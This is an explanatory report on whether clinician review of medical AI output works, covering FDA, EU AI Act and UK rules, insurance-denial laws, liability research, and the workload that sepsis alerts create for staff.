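A draft report contains many claims, whereas a mark on an image is only one. If a draft contains ten statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors occur independently, only about 90% of drafts will be entirely correct. A radiologist who signs 100 reports a day would see about ten drafts with errors. Some errors would be trivial, but others might not be, such as a statement that there is no collapsed lung when there is one. Software that marks images would have left that part of the X-ray unmarked if it had missed the collapsed lung, but the draft gives the radiologist a definite statement that she has to contradict.

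The usual reader study also needs changes to suit these tools. Two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words and both be right, so researchers have to decide which differences would matter to the patient. They then have to compare the signed reports, since an error in the draft is harmless if the radiologist removes it. The most direct test would be to give radiologists some drafts with known errors and count how many errors remain after they sign.

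Time matters even more here, because hospitals will buy these products largely to save it. If a radiologist takes four minutes to write a report herself and the hospital expects her to approve a draft in two, the study has to test two-minute approvals. A study in which she spends four minutes on every draft could produce excellent results that no hospital would get in practice.

### The FDA's discussion paper

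The FDA was already dealing with developers like these when it released its discussion paper on generative AI devices on August 18, 2026. The paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, according to Innolitics. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

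Binding rules, or even guidance, may be far off. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance took years more. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news site STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", as Mondaq reports.

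The paper's grid has two axes, independence and the consequences of error, and action under a clinician's supervision ranks as less risky than fully autonomous action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders as examples of taking action. A developer that added a supervising clinician to an autonomous product would therefore lower its risk level on the grid, even if the software made as many mistakes as before.

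It is unclear how much supervision a product would need for this. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) refers to action "with varying degrees of human oversight". That could describe a doctor who approves each prescription after seeing the patient, or one who scrolls through 300 prescriptions at the end of the day. A draft radiology report is also hard to classify, because it could be seen as information for the radiologist or as a diagnosis that the software makes under her supervision.

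The effect of a lower place on the grid is also unclear. Covington points out that the agency does not specify how much testing it would expect in each region, or how the regions correspond to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices.

The FDA recognises that review has limits. Hall Render reports that the agency highlights functions that measure something, process a signal or analyse a sample from the body, because users may be unable to judge independently whether the output is correct. If a device reports a potassium level of 4.1 when the true level is 6.1, a level that can stop the heart, a doctor can't see the mistake from the number. She could order a second test, but the normal result gives her no reason to. A supervising clinician, however qualified, adds little protection against this kind of error.

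### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is modelled on how medicine trains and accredits clinicians. According to Mondaq, the agency points out that nobody tests doctors on every case they could ever meet. Doctors pass examinations and then show in practice that they can do the work. Software that accepts any question cannot be tested in every situation either, so the FDA is asking whether a similar combination would work for it.

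The examination would be a set of benchmark tests that the manufacturer runs on the finished product rather than on the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements, including whether the product recognises an emergency, stays within its purpose, expresses uncertainty and defers to a clinician when it should. Products that carry out several steps by themselves would also have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. Innolitics places automation bias under communication. A benchmark might detect overconfident wording, but only a test with people can show whether that wording misleads clinicians.

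The practical part, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, could take five forms. Innolitics gives them in order of increasing rigour, and they differ a great deal in what they could reveal about a supervising clinician:

| Form of confirmation | What the researchers do | What they could learn about clinician review |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the product on past patients' data | Nothing, as no clinician uses the output |
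| Shadow deployment | Run it in a working clinic and hide the output from those giving care | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Standardised patient interactions | Have trained actors play patients | Little, unless a supervising clinician takes part |
| Clinician adjudication | Ask clinicians to judge the output on real cases | Whether careful experts can recognise errors |
| Prospective study | Follow the product's use with new patients | How many errors users correct, if the researchers record both the output and the final decision |

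The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. This is reasonable because such studies are slow and expensive, and shadow deployment can expose a bad product without putting patients at risk. But a product could then be authorised for use under clinician supervision without having been tested that way. If the FDA treats supervision as lowering risk, it would make sense to test the supervision as well.

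The comparison with doctors is also imperfect because a junior doctor's supervisor usually knows more than she does. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests judging a device against a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", as quoted by Innolitics. A device that only matches the median clinician is still at least as good as about half of the clinicians who might review it. Those clinicians could catch some of its errors, because people and software often go wrong on different cases, but it would be unsafe to assume that they would catch most of them.

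The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and hospitals, objects to the idea of general competence in its comments to the FDA. It asks for tests of the particular tasks a product will perform and the conditions under which it fails. Such tests seem safer for a narrow product, because LLMs sometimes answer a hard question correctly and get a simple one wrong, whereas a doctor who passes a hard examination can be trusted with most easier questions. Task-specific tests are less helpful for a product that answers whatever a user asks, since nobody can list all its tasks in advance.

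The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells the testing and regulatory services that this would require, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. One proposal is for independent clinicians to review a sample of outputs. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 outputs, they would have to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Until they had reviewed that many, patients would depend on the clinicians using the product, who would know least about how it fails during this early period.

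### How much credit supervision deserves

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. By then, stakeholders had filed more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, providers and medical technology firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The dispute predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

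The Chamber argues that human supervision should count in a device's favour. It wants the axis for consequences to reflect what happens between the output and the patient's care, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" and how urgent the decision is. It also wants the FDA to consider "meaningful human oversight" when deciding how much evidence a manufacturer must supply. For the same reason, it opposes treating tools as riskier simply because patients use them. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment is much less risky than one that tells her to change her medication now.

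The Chamber is right that the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and its point about urgency agrees with the FDA's treatment of decision support. But a manufacturer can document a reviewer's presence and qualifications without knowing how many errors she catches, and the FDA can't work that out from her qualifications. Suppose one product makes a serious error in 1% of cases and acts alone, while another makes one in 4% and a specialist approves each action. The specialist has to catch three quarters of the errors to make the second product as safe as the first, and more if she also changes some correct outputs for the worse.

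A fairer rule would credit clinician review in proportion to the catch rate the manufacturer has measured among clinicians like the intended users, working with the time they will really have. Measuring that rate would cost more than naming a reviewer in the instructions. But the rule would reward companies that make their products' errors easier to see, which the present grid does not obviously do.

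Many clinicians are reluctant to take on the role of reviewing AI output. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. If they are right, a doctor's review of the output is a weak reason for a developer to do less testing.

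## Laws that require oversight, and who is liable when it fails

Some laws go further than an instruction in a device's labelling and assign a legal duty of oversight. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, splits this duty between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, the hospital or practice that uses it.

### What the developer must make possible

Article 14 of the act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. The act therefore relies on the overseer to deal with errors that the design has not removed, much as a manufacturer's risk analysis relies on a warning.

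The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For software that marks fractures on X-rays, they might look like this:

| What the overseer must be able to do | A radiologist's version |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it works poorly on children's bones, and notice if it marks nothing all morning |
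| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that she may trust its marks too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 70% beside a mark means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Report a fracture that it did not mark |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Switch it off if it starts marking every X-ray |

A developer could probably provide most of this with a good manual and a short course. The right to override adds little for this kind of tool, because a radiologist can already override it by writing something different in her report.

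The item on automation bias is unusual because laws rarely name a psychological tendency, but it requires only awareness. A radiologist may know that people over-rely on software and still not know which of today's 100 outputs is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether awareness is enough. It also points out that the act divides responsibility unevenly. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but its causes include working conditions, such as how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, which the hospital decides.

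Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The act does not require a second person to confirm a cancer diagnosis.

### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A doctor who runs her own practice is also a deployer, so she would have to assign oversight to herself.

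If a family practice buys software because it has no dermatologist, a strict reading of the competence requirement would oblige the practice to find one to oversee the software. A more workable reading would require the family doctor to know the software's limits and when to refer a patient.

"Support" could include enough time for the review, although Article 26 sets no minimum. The deployer may organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures specified by the provider. The provider could still considerably affect how clinicians review the output, because the hospital must follow the instructions for use. If those instructions required radiologists to read each X-ray before looking at the software's marks, a hospital that showed them the marks first would be breaking the law. But such an instruction would make the product slower to use than a competitor's, so few companies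 are likely to include one voluntarily.

Hospitals must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, and report serious incidents. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may show how often clinicians changed the output, but Article 26 does not require anyone to calculate this. A deployer that breaches the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

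### Medical devices and the new dates

In the EU, an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Notified bodies, which are organisations designated by national governments, carry out these assessments. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI devices fall into the high-risk group, including software for imaging and clinical decision support. An AI tool that American law exempts from device regulation because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations may therefore be high-risk in the EU. A general chatbot normally falls outside device law in Europe too.

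None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The text of the Omnibus, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess products. Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use unchanged software for years after 2028 without its developer having to meet Article 14.

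The Omnibus also weakened Article 4 of the act, which had already required hospitals to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Hospitals now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, so a hospital might comply by offering a course, even if few of its doctors attend.

The Commission could narrow the oversight rules further before they take effect. A new provision allows it to limit some of the act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The provision covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the Commission could limit the developer's duty in Article 14 but not the hospital's in Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to decide which requirements to limit.

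A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could remove both articles from medicine by changing the Medical Device Regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026), in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*, explain that the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to devices. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law, taking the Act's rules into account. Device law mainly binds manufacturers, so it is unclear whether hospitals would still have any duty like the one in Article 26.

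The industry association MedTech Europe supports a single set of rules, arguing that device law is already rigorous and that a second layer adds paperwork without making products safer. This argument is persuasive for requirements that appear in both laws, such as risk management, but less so for oversight. Device law requires manufacturers to consider errors in use and their users' training, but it does not mention automation bias.

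EU governments and the European Parliament rejected a similar change when they negotiated the Omnibus, and the proposal to revise device law is still going through the legislature. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, warns that its members may need a new designation under the AI Act and that the procedure might not open until early 2027. Developers are therefore preparing for rules that may not apply to them, and notified bodies may not be ready to check their work.

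### Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate nearly all such devices. In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under the seventh, developers should focus on how well the "human-AI team" performs, instead of testing only the model. This is a better target than awareness of automation bias because a developer can measure it. However, the principles aren't binding.

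The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, also holds them professionally responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. NHS standards require both the supplier of health software and the organisation using it to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees the analysis of the software's hazards. The officer could object to a workflow that gives doctors ten seconds per case, while an individual doctor often has to work with it.

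In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by Alastair Denniston, an eye specialist and professor of regulatory science. The commission was to recommend a new framework, which the MHRA planned to publish in 2026. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to modernise the rules, how to keep patients safe as products change after they go on sale, and how to share responsibility among regulators, companies, health care organisations and individual clinicians. The last question matters in the NHS because a patient who sues over hospital care normally sues the trust that employs the doctor. The trust might therefore have to pay for a software error that its doctor could not have detected, even though the trust has never seen how the software works.

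### State laws on insurance denials

Several American states require professional review of health insurers' decisions to refuse payment for care they don't consider medically necessary. Insurers sometimes make these decisions before the patient has received the care, and they increasingly use software to sort the cases.

Such laws are meant to prevent cases like one at Cigna, a large insurer. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, signing every refusal but spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna used a simple program that compared diagnoses with tests. The company replied that the program sped up routine payments and did not deny anyone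 care, because the patients had already had the tests.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgement before a health plan refuses a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* explains that the director may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. The law still allows software to gather the facts and recommend a refusal.

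California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, as well as the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

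So signing a batch of refusals would not count as review in Arizona or California, but it is less clear what would. Suppose a medical director opens each file, reads a summary the software wrote and agrees with its refusal after 30 seconds. She has looked at each case individually, but she may have seen only the facts the software selected. This would be harder to defend under California's law, which lists what she must consider, than under Arizona's. Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to test whether reviewers reverse bad recommendations.

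Proving what happened may also be difficult. Knight, in an article from CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to health plans, writes that most plans can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation that person saw.

These laws concentrate review on one kind of error, a sensible feature that the rules for clinical AI generally lack. Insurers may still approve care automatically, since a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. But the reviewer works for a company that saves money when she agrees with a refusal, and a radiologist has no comparable reason to want the software to be right. The laws also have limited reach, because many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and a federal law largely prevents states from regulating such plans.

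The American Hospital Association told the federal health department in February 2026 that refusals of care should involve clinicians, not AI alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*.

### When a patient sues the clinician

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is roughly what a competent professional in the same field would have done. English courts usually accept a decision if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it and that opinion is logical. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) relies largely on disputes over older kinds of software.

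Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how the ordinary American rules would probably apply. In four of their combinations, the patient comes to harm:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Not liable, since she gave standard care |
| Standard care | Rejects it | Liable, since she departed from standard care |
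| Unusual care | Follows it | Liable, for the same reason |
| Unusual care | Rejects it | Not liable, even though the AI was right |

On this analysis, the legally safest way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway. She has a reason to ignore it when it might be most useful, such as when it correctly recommends an unusually high dose. Standard care also includes checking for problems such as allergies, so if she gives penicillin to an allergic patient, she can't defend herself by showing that the software recommended it.

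In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge such cases. They gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four stories matching the rows of the table. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not judge her more favourably for rejecting it. Participants seem to have considered the standard of care, which is the legal test, but also to have given doctors some credit for following the AI.

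In a second experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, 73% sided with the patient. The results for a missed lung cancer followed the same pattern.

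The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so participants were judging her partly by the software's findings. This gives radiologists a reason to act on marks they believe are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 screening scans, 99 of the 108 marked scans were healthy. A radiologist who dismisses a mark takes a small risk of a lawsuit in which that mark would be the main evidence against her, while the burden of another test falls mostly on the patient. Fear of liability may therefore worsen automation bias by encouraging errors of commission, and it does little to make radiologists search the unmarked scans more carefully.

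Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms cut the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case. The effect was smaller and uncertain for lung cancer. A hospital that records a product's error rates might therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk when they disagree with the product.

Participants in these experiments read short scenarios on a screen, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates for hours or days. Most malpractice claims end without a trial. The experiments are still useful because lawyers settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do.

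### When a patient sues the developer

Suing the developer is possible but often harder. In the United States, courts have been inconsistent about whether software is a product, which matters because makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful. Courts in most states also hold that a manufacturer of drugs or devices meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If the developer used the labelling to tell doctors to check every output, it can argue that the error reached the patient because the doctor didn't check. A developer of exempt decision support may have an even better argument, because Criterion 4 required it to intend that clinicians not rely primarily on its recommendations.

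FDA authorisation gives most developers little protection from lawsuits. Nearly all AI devices came through the 510(k) route, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) mostly allows claims under state law about the safety of such devices. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, that premarket approval blocks most of these claims. Hospitals may find their contract with the developer a bigger obstacle to recovering money, because it can limit the developer's liability or make the hospital cover the cost of claims.

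The EU is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

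### The dispute of October 2026

The provider groups whose comments Vaidya reported want the FDA to make developers responsible for generative AI devices. The agency can't decide who compensates an injured patient, which is mainly a matter for state courts, but it can decide how much evidence developers must produce and how closely they must monitor their products. Courts may take those duties into account.

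Providers have a strong argument that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. A developer knows what data it used for training, sees complaints from all its customers and can correct a fault in every copy at once. A small hospital might see a rare error twice a year and take it for bad luck. If developers had to pay for such errors, they would also have more reason to find them.

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, has called for the FDA to oversee AI tools according to their risk. Since 2019, its policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for their systems' failures and carry insurance. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, comes close to this, as it has said that it takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses. But the policy gives companies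 an incentive to add a reviewing doctor to their products, because they can then pass much of the liability to her, whether or not she can detect the software's mistakes.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce takes a position closer to that of developers. It asks the FDA to judge a device's performance under "defined intended-use conditions". By that logic, a developer should be responsible for how its product performs in the conditions it was built for, but not for everything a hospital might do with it.

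Developers have good arguments against being liable for every error. They don't choose the hospital's scanners or examine the patient, and they can't see when a clinic gives its doctors only 20 seconds to review each draft. If they had to pay for every error, they might also withdraw useful tools or add so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them. Doctors would also have less reason to check the output carefully.

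Hospitals, clinicians and developers are each able to prevent different errors. If a hospital uses software for adults on children, against the instructions, the hospital could have prevented the harm. If the screen shows the wrong patient's name and the doctor signs anyway, the doctor could have prevented it. But if the software reports a plausible but false potassium level, only the developer had a realistic chance of preventing the error. A court could divide liability on this basis if it knew how often competent clinicians detect each type of error. At present, it would usually have to rely on experts' opinions, because developers seldom have to measure how often clinicians catch these errors.

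### Whether oversight rules give false reassurance

The most serious criticism of these laws is that they can do harm even when everyone obeys them. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could overrule the software, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, yet the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person overseeing it. When the algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame that person.

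The argument starts with a regulator that doubts a tool is safe enough to act alone, so it allows the tool on condition that a person checks the output. The person can't detect most of the errors, so the tool is about as dangerous as before. But patients and hospitals now believe that somebody has dealt with the danger, and nobody looks for a better solution, such as improving the tool or refusing to use it.

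According to Knight, a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* observed that a human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance rather than real protection. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers.

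Green's evidence does not transfer directly to medicine. He was writing about governments, whose staff may have little information about a case beyond what the algorithm uses. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. She can also notice some failures without being able to judge each output, for example when the software reports the same finding for every patient after an update. And if the law stopped requiring oversight, some hospitals would keep using flawed tools with nobody in a position to intervene.

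The best answer to Green is that a law requiring oversight can give regulators a reason to reject a tool. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system *effectively*. Suppose a test showed that radiologists caught only one in ten of the fractures a product missed. A regulator could conclude that radiologists could not effectively oversee that part of the product's work, and require the developer to make the errors easier to see or the software more accurate. Green similarly recommends that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review its case.

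Whether a product meets an oversight requirement depends on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight is effective. A checklist might require a manual, a training course and a way to override the output. A product could meet all three requirements and still make errors that no radiologist can see. An experiment could reveal this problem, but its cost would be hard on small companies, and its results might not apply to a hospital with less experienced staff.

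Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act draw on current research into how people work with AI and make both providers and deployers accountable. For medical devices, there is still time to do this before August 2028. If the standards require only documents and an override button, Green's criticism will also apply to European hospitals.

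## What independent review requires

A clinician needs more than a manual and an override button to catch a wrong output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that anyone overseeing a system needs to be able to avert the harm, know when to act, control her own conduct, and want to avert the harm. Clinicians generally want to protect their patients, and they can order a test or change a prescription. They more often struggle to know when an output is wrong, which depends on several narrower conditions.

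### Seven conditions

The clinician needs time to check the output as well as read it. She can read a software-drafted note of a 20-minute consultation in one minute, but to find a symptom the draft leaves out, she has to recall the conversation or listen to a recording. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* argues that clinicians have a "finite verification budget", and that a documentation tool loses its standing in a hospital once checking it takes more effort than they can spare. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports legal scholar Price's warning that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded settings. Those settings may also have the most to gain from AI, because they tend to lack specialists.

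The doctor also needs to see the evidence that the AI used. Suppose software that monitors for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, raises a patient's score overnight because a nurse typed a temperature of 40.1°C instead of 37.1°C. If the alert shows the temperature, the doctor can take it again. If it shows only the score, she may start antibiotics for a patient who is well.

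Seeing the evidence doesn't help a clinician much unless she can understand how it leads to the output. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic, which supplies record software to many American hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version combines 66 inputs into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage risk. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at the University of Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. With those settings, a score of 25 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Atlanta, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the score means.

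A clinician's review is a weaker check if the AI's answer has already shaped her judgement. For example, a woman becomes breathless after a long flight, and the software suggests pneumonia. A doctor who reads the suggestion first may ask about fever and cough, find a slight fever and stop there. If she had examined the patient first, she might have thought of a blood clot in the lung. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may be less likely to consider uncommon diagnoses once an AI model has suggested a plausible one, and may look less closely at an output that matches what they already suspect. Forming a view first is therefore only partial protection, because an output that matches a doctor's mistaken hunch can make her surer of it.

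A clinician who couldn't do a task unaided can check very little of the software's output, even with plenty of time and a clear explanation. For example, a nurse in a remote clinic may use software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. She can notice that the image is blurred or belongs to another patient. But if she never learned to read X-rays, she can't tell whether the shadow the software marked is tuberculosis or an old scar, and a course on how AI works won't teach her that.

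The clinician needs the authority to disagree without too much effort or legal risk. A junior doctor may be free to dismiss a sepsis alert, but if that takes a written reason and a 3 a.m. call to a senior colleague, while accepting it takes one click, she will probably accept some alerts she thinks are wrong. Fear of a lawsuit may push her the same way, as the experiments with mock jurors suggest. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a "no-win" position in which physicians must rely on opaque tools and answer for the results. Disagreeing can also be too easy. If dismissing an alert takes one click and following it takes half an hour of tests, a busy doctor will dismiss some alerts that are right.

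Independent review also requires feedback, because a clinician can't learn where a tool fails unless she finds out when it was wrong. A radiologist who dismisses a mark may never hear that another hospital diagnosed the patient with cancer two years later. Feedback on sepsis alerts is hard to interpret even when it arrives. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have had sepsis.

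Individual clinicians also see too few cases to judge a tool's overall performance. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, quotes a legal and policy expert who compares relying on the reviewing physician to a football team ordering "everybody off the field except the goalie". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs from what it calls systemic oversight, in which someone examines the results of many cases over days or weeks. A hospital could give that job to a safety officer, who would then have to report the findings to the clinicians.

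### How sepsis alerts use up time

Clinician review is difficult for sepsis because staff have to act quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and when a score passes the hospital's threshold, somebody has to decide whether the patient is in danger.

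The best-known results are out of date because they concern the version of the sepsis model that Epic released in 2018. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan. That version sent an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a 2026 meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Epic replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested its first-generation models.

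Version 2 came out in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

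Most of the alerts a doctor or nurse receives are not followed by sepsis. Wong and colleagues estimated that a health system would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case beginning within the next 12 hours. If a proper check of each alert took five minutes, clinicians would spend 105 to 175 minutes on checks for each case caught.

Tuttle and colleagues found a similar problem at three hospitals around Boston, which were running the model without adjusting it locally or showing staff the scores. When the researchers counted each patient once, the model produced six false alerts for every true one. That rose to 24 when they judged each prediction by what happened in the next eight hours, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

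Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for some hours to save time. In Tuttle and colleagues' preprint, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. If a false alert comes early and the patient develops sepsis later that day, muting can block the alert that would have been right. Muting gives clinicians more time to check each alert, but they may never see the alerts most worth checking.

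The burden can be heavier with children, in whom sepsis is rare. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of about 167,000 emergency visits in New York. Epic's children's model detected 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. Epic objected that the study defined sepsis differently from the model, and pointed to a hospital where children with sepsis received fluids faster after the model was introduced. At the health system in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), an alert interrupts the nurse and prompts staff to call a "sepsis huddle". If every alert led to a five-minute huddle of three people and 3% of alerts were correct, the huddles would take more than eight hours of staff time per correct alert.

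The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because clinicians must act too quickly to carry out the review that Criterion 4 expects. In May, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the agency had cleared its sepsis monitor, which the company called the first continuous AI monitor of its kind to be cleared. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study at five hospitals in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. The result is encouraging, but clinicians who have time to act on an alert probably also have more time for the rest of the patient's care, which may explain part of the difference.

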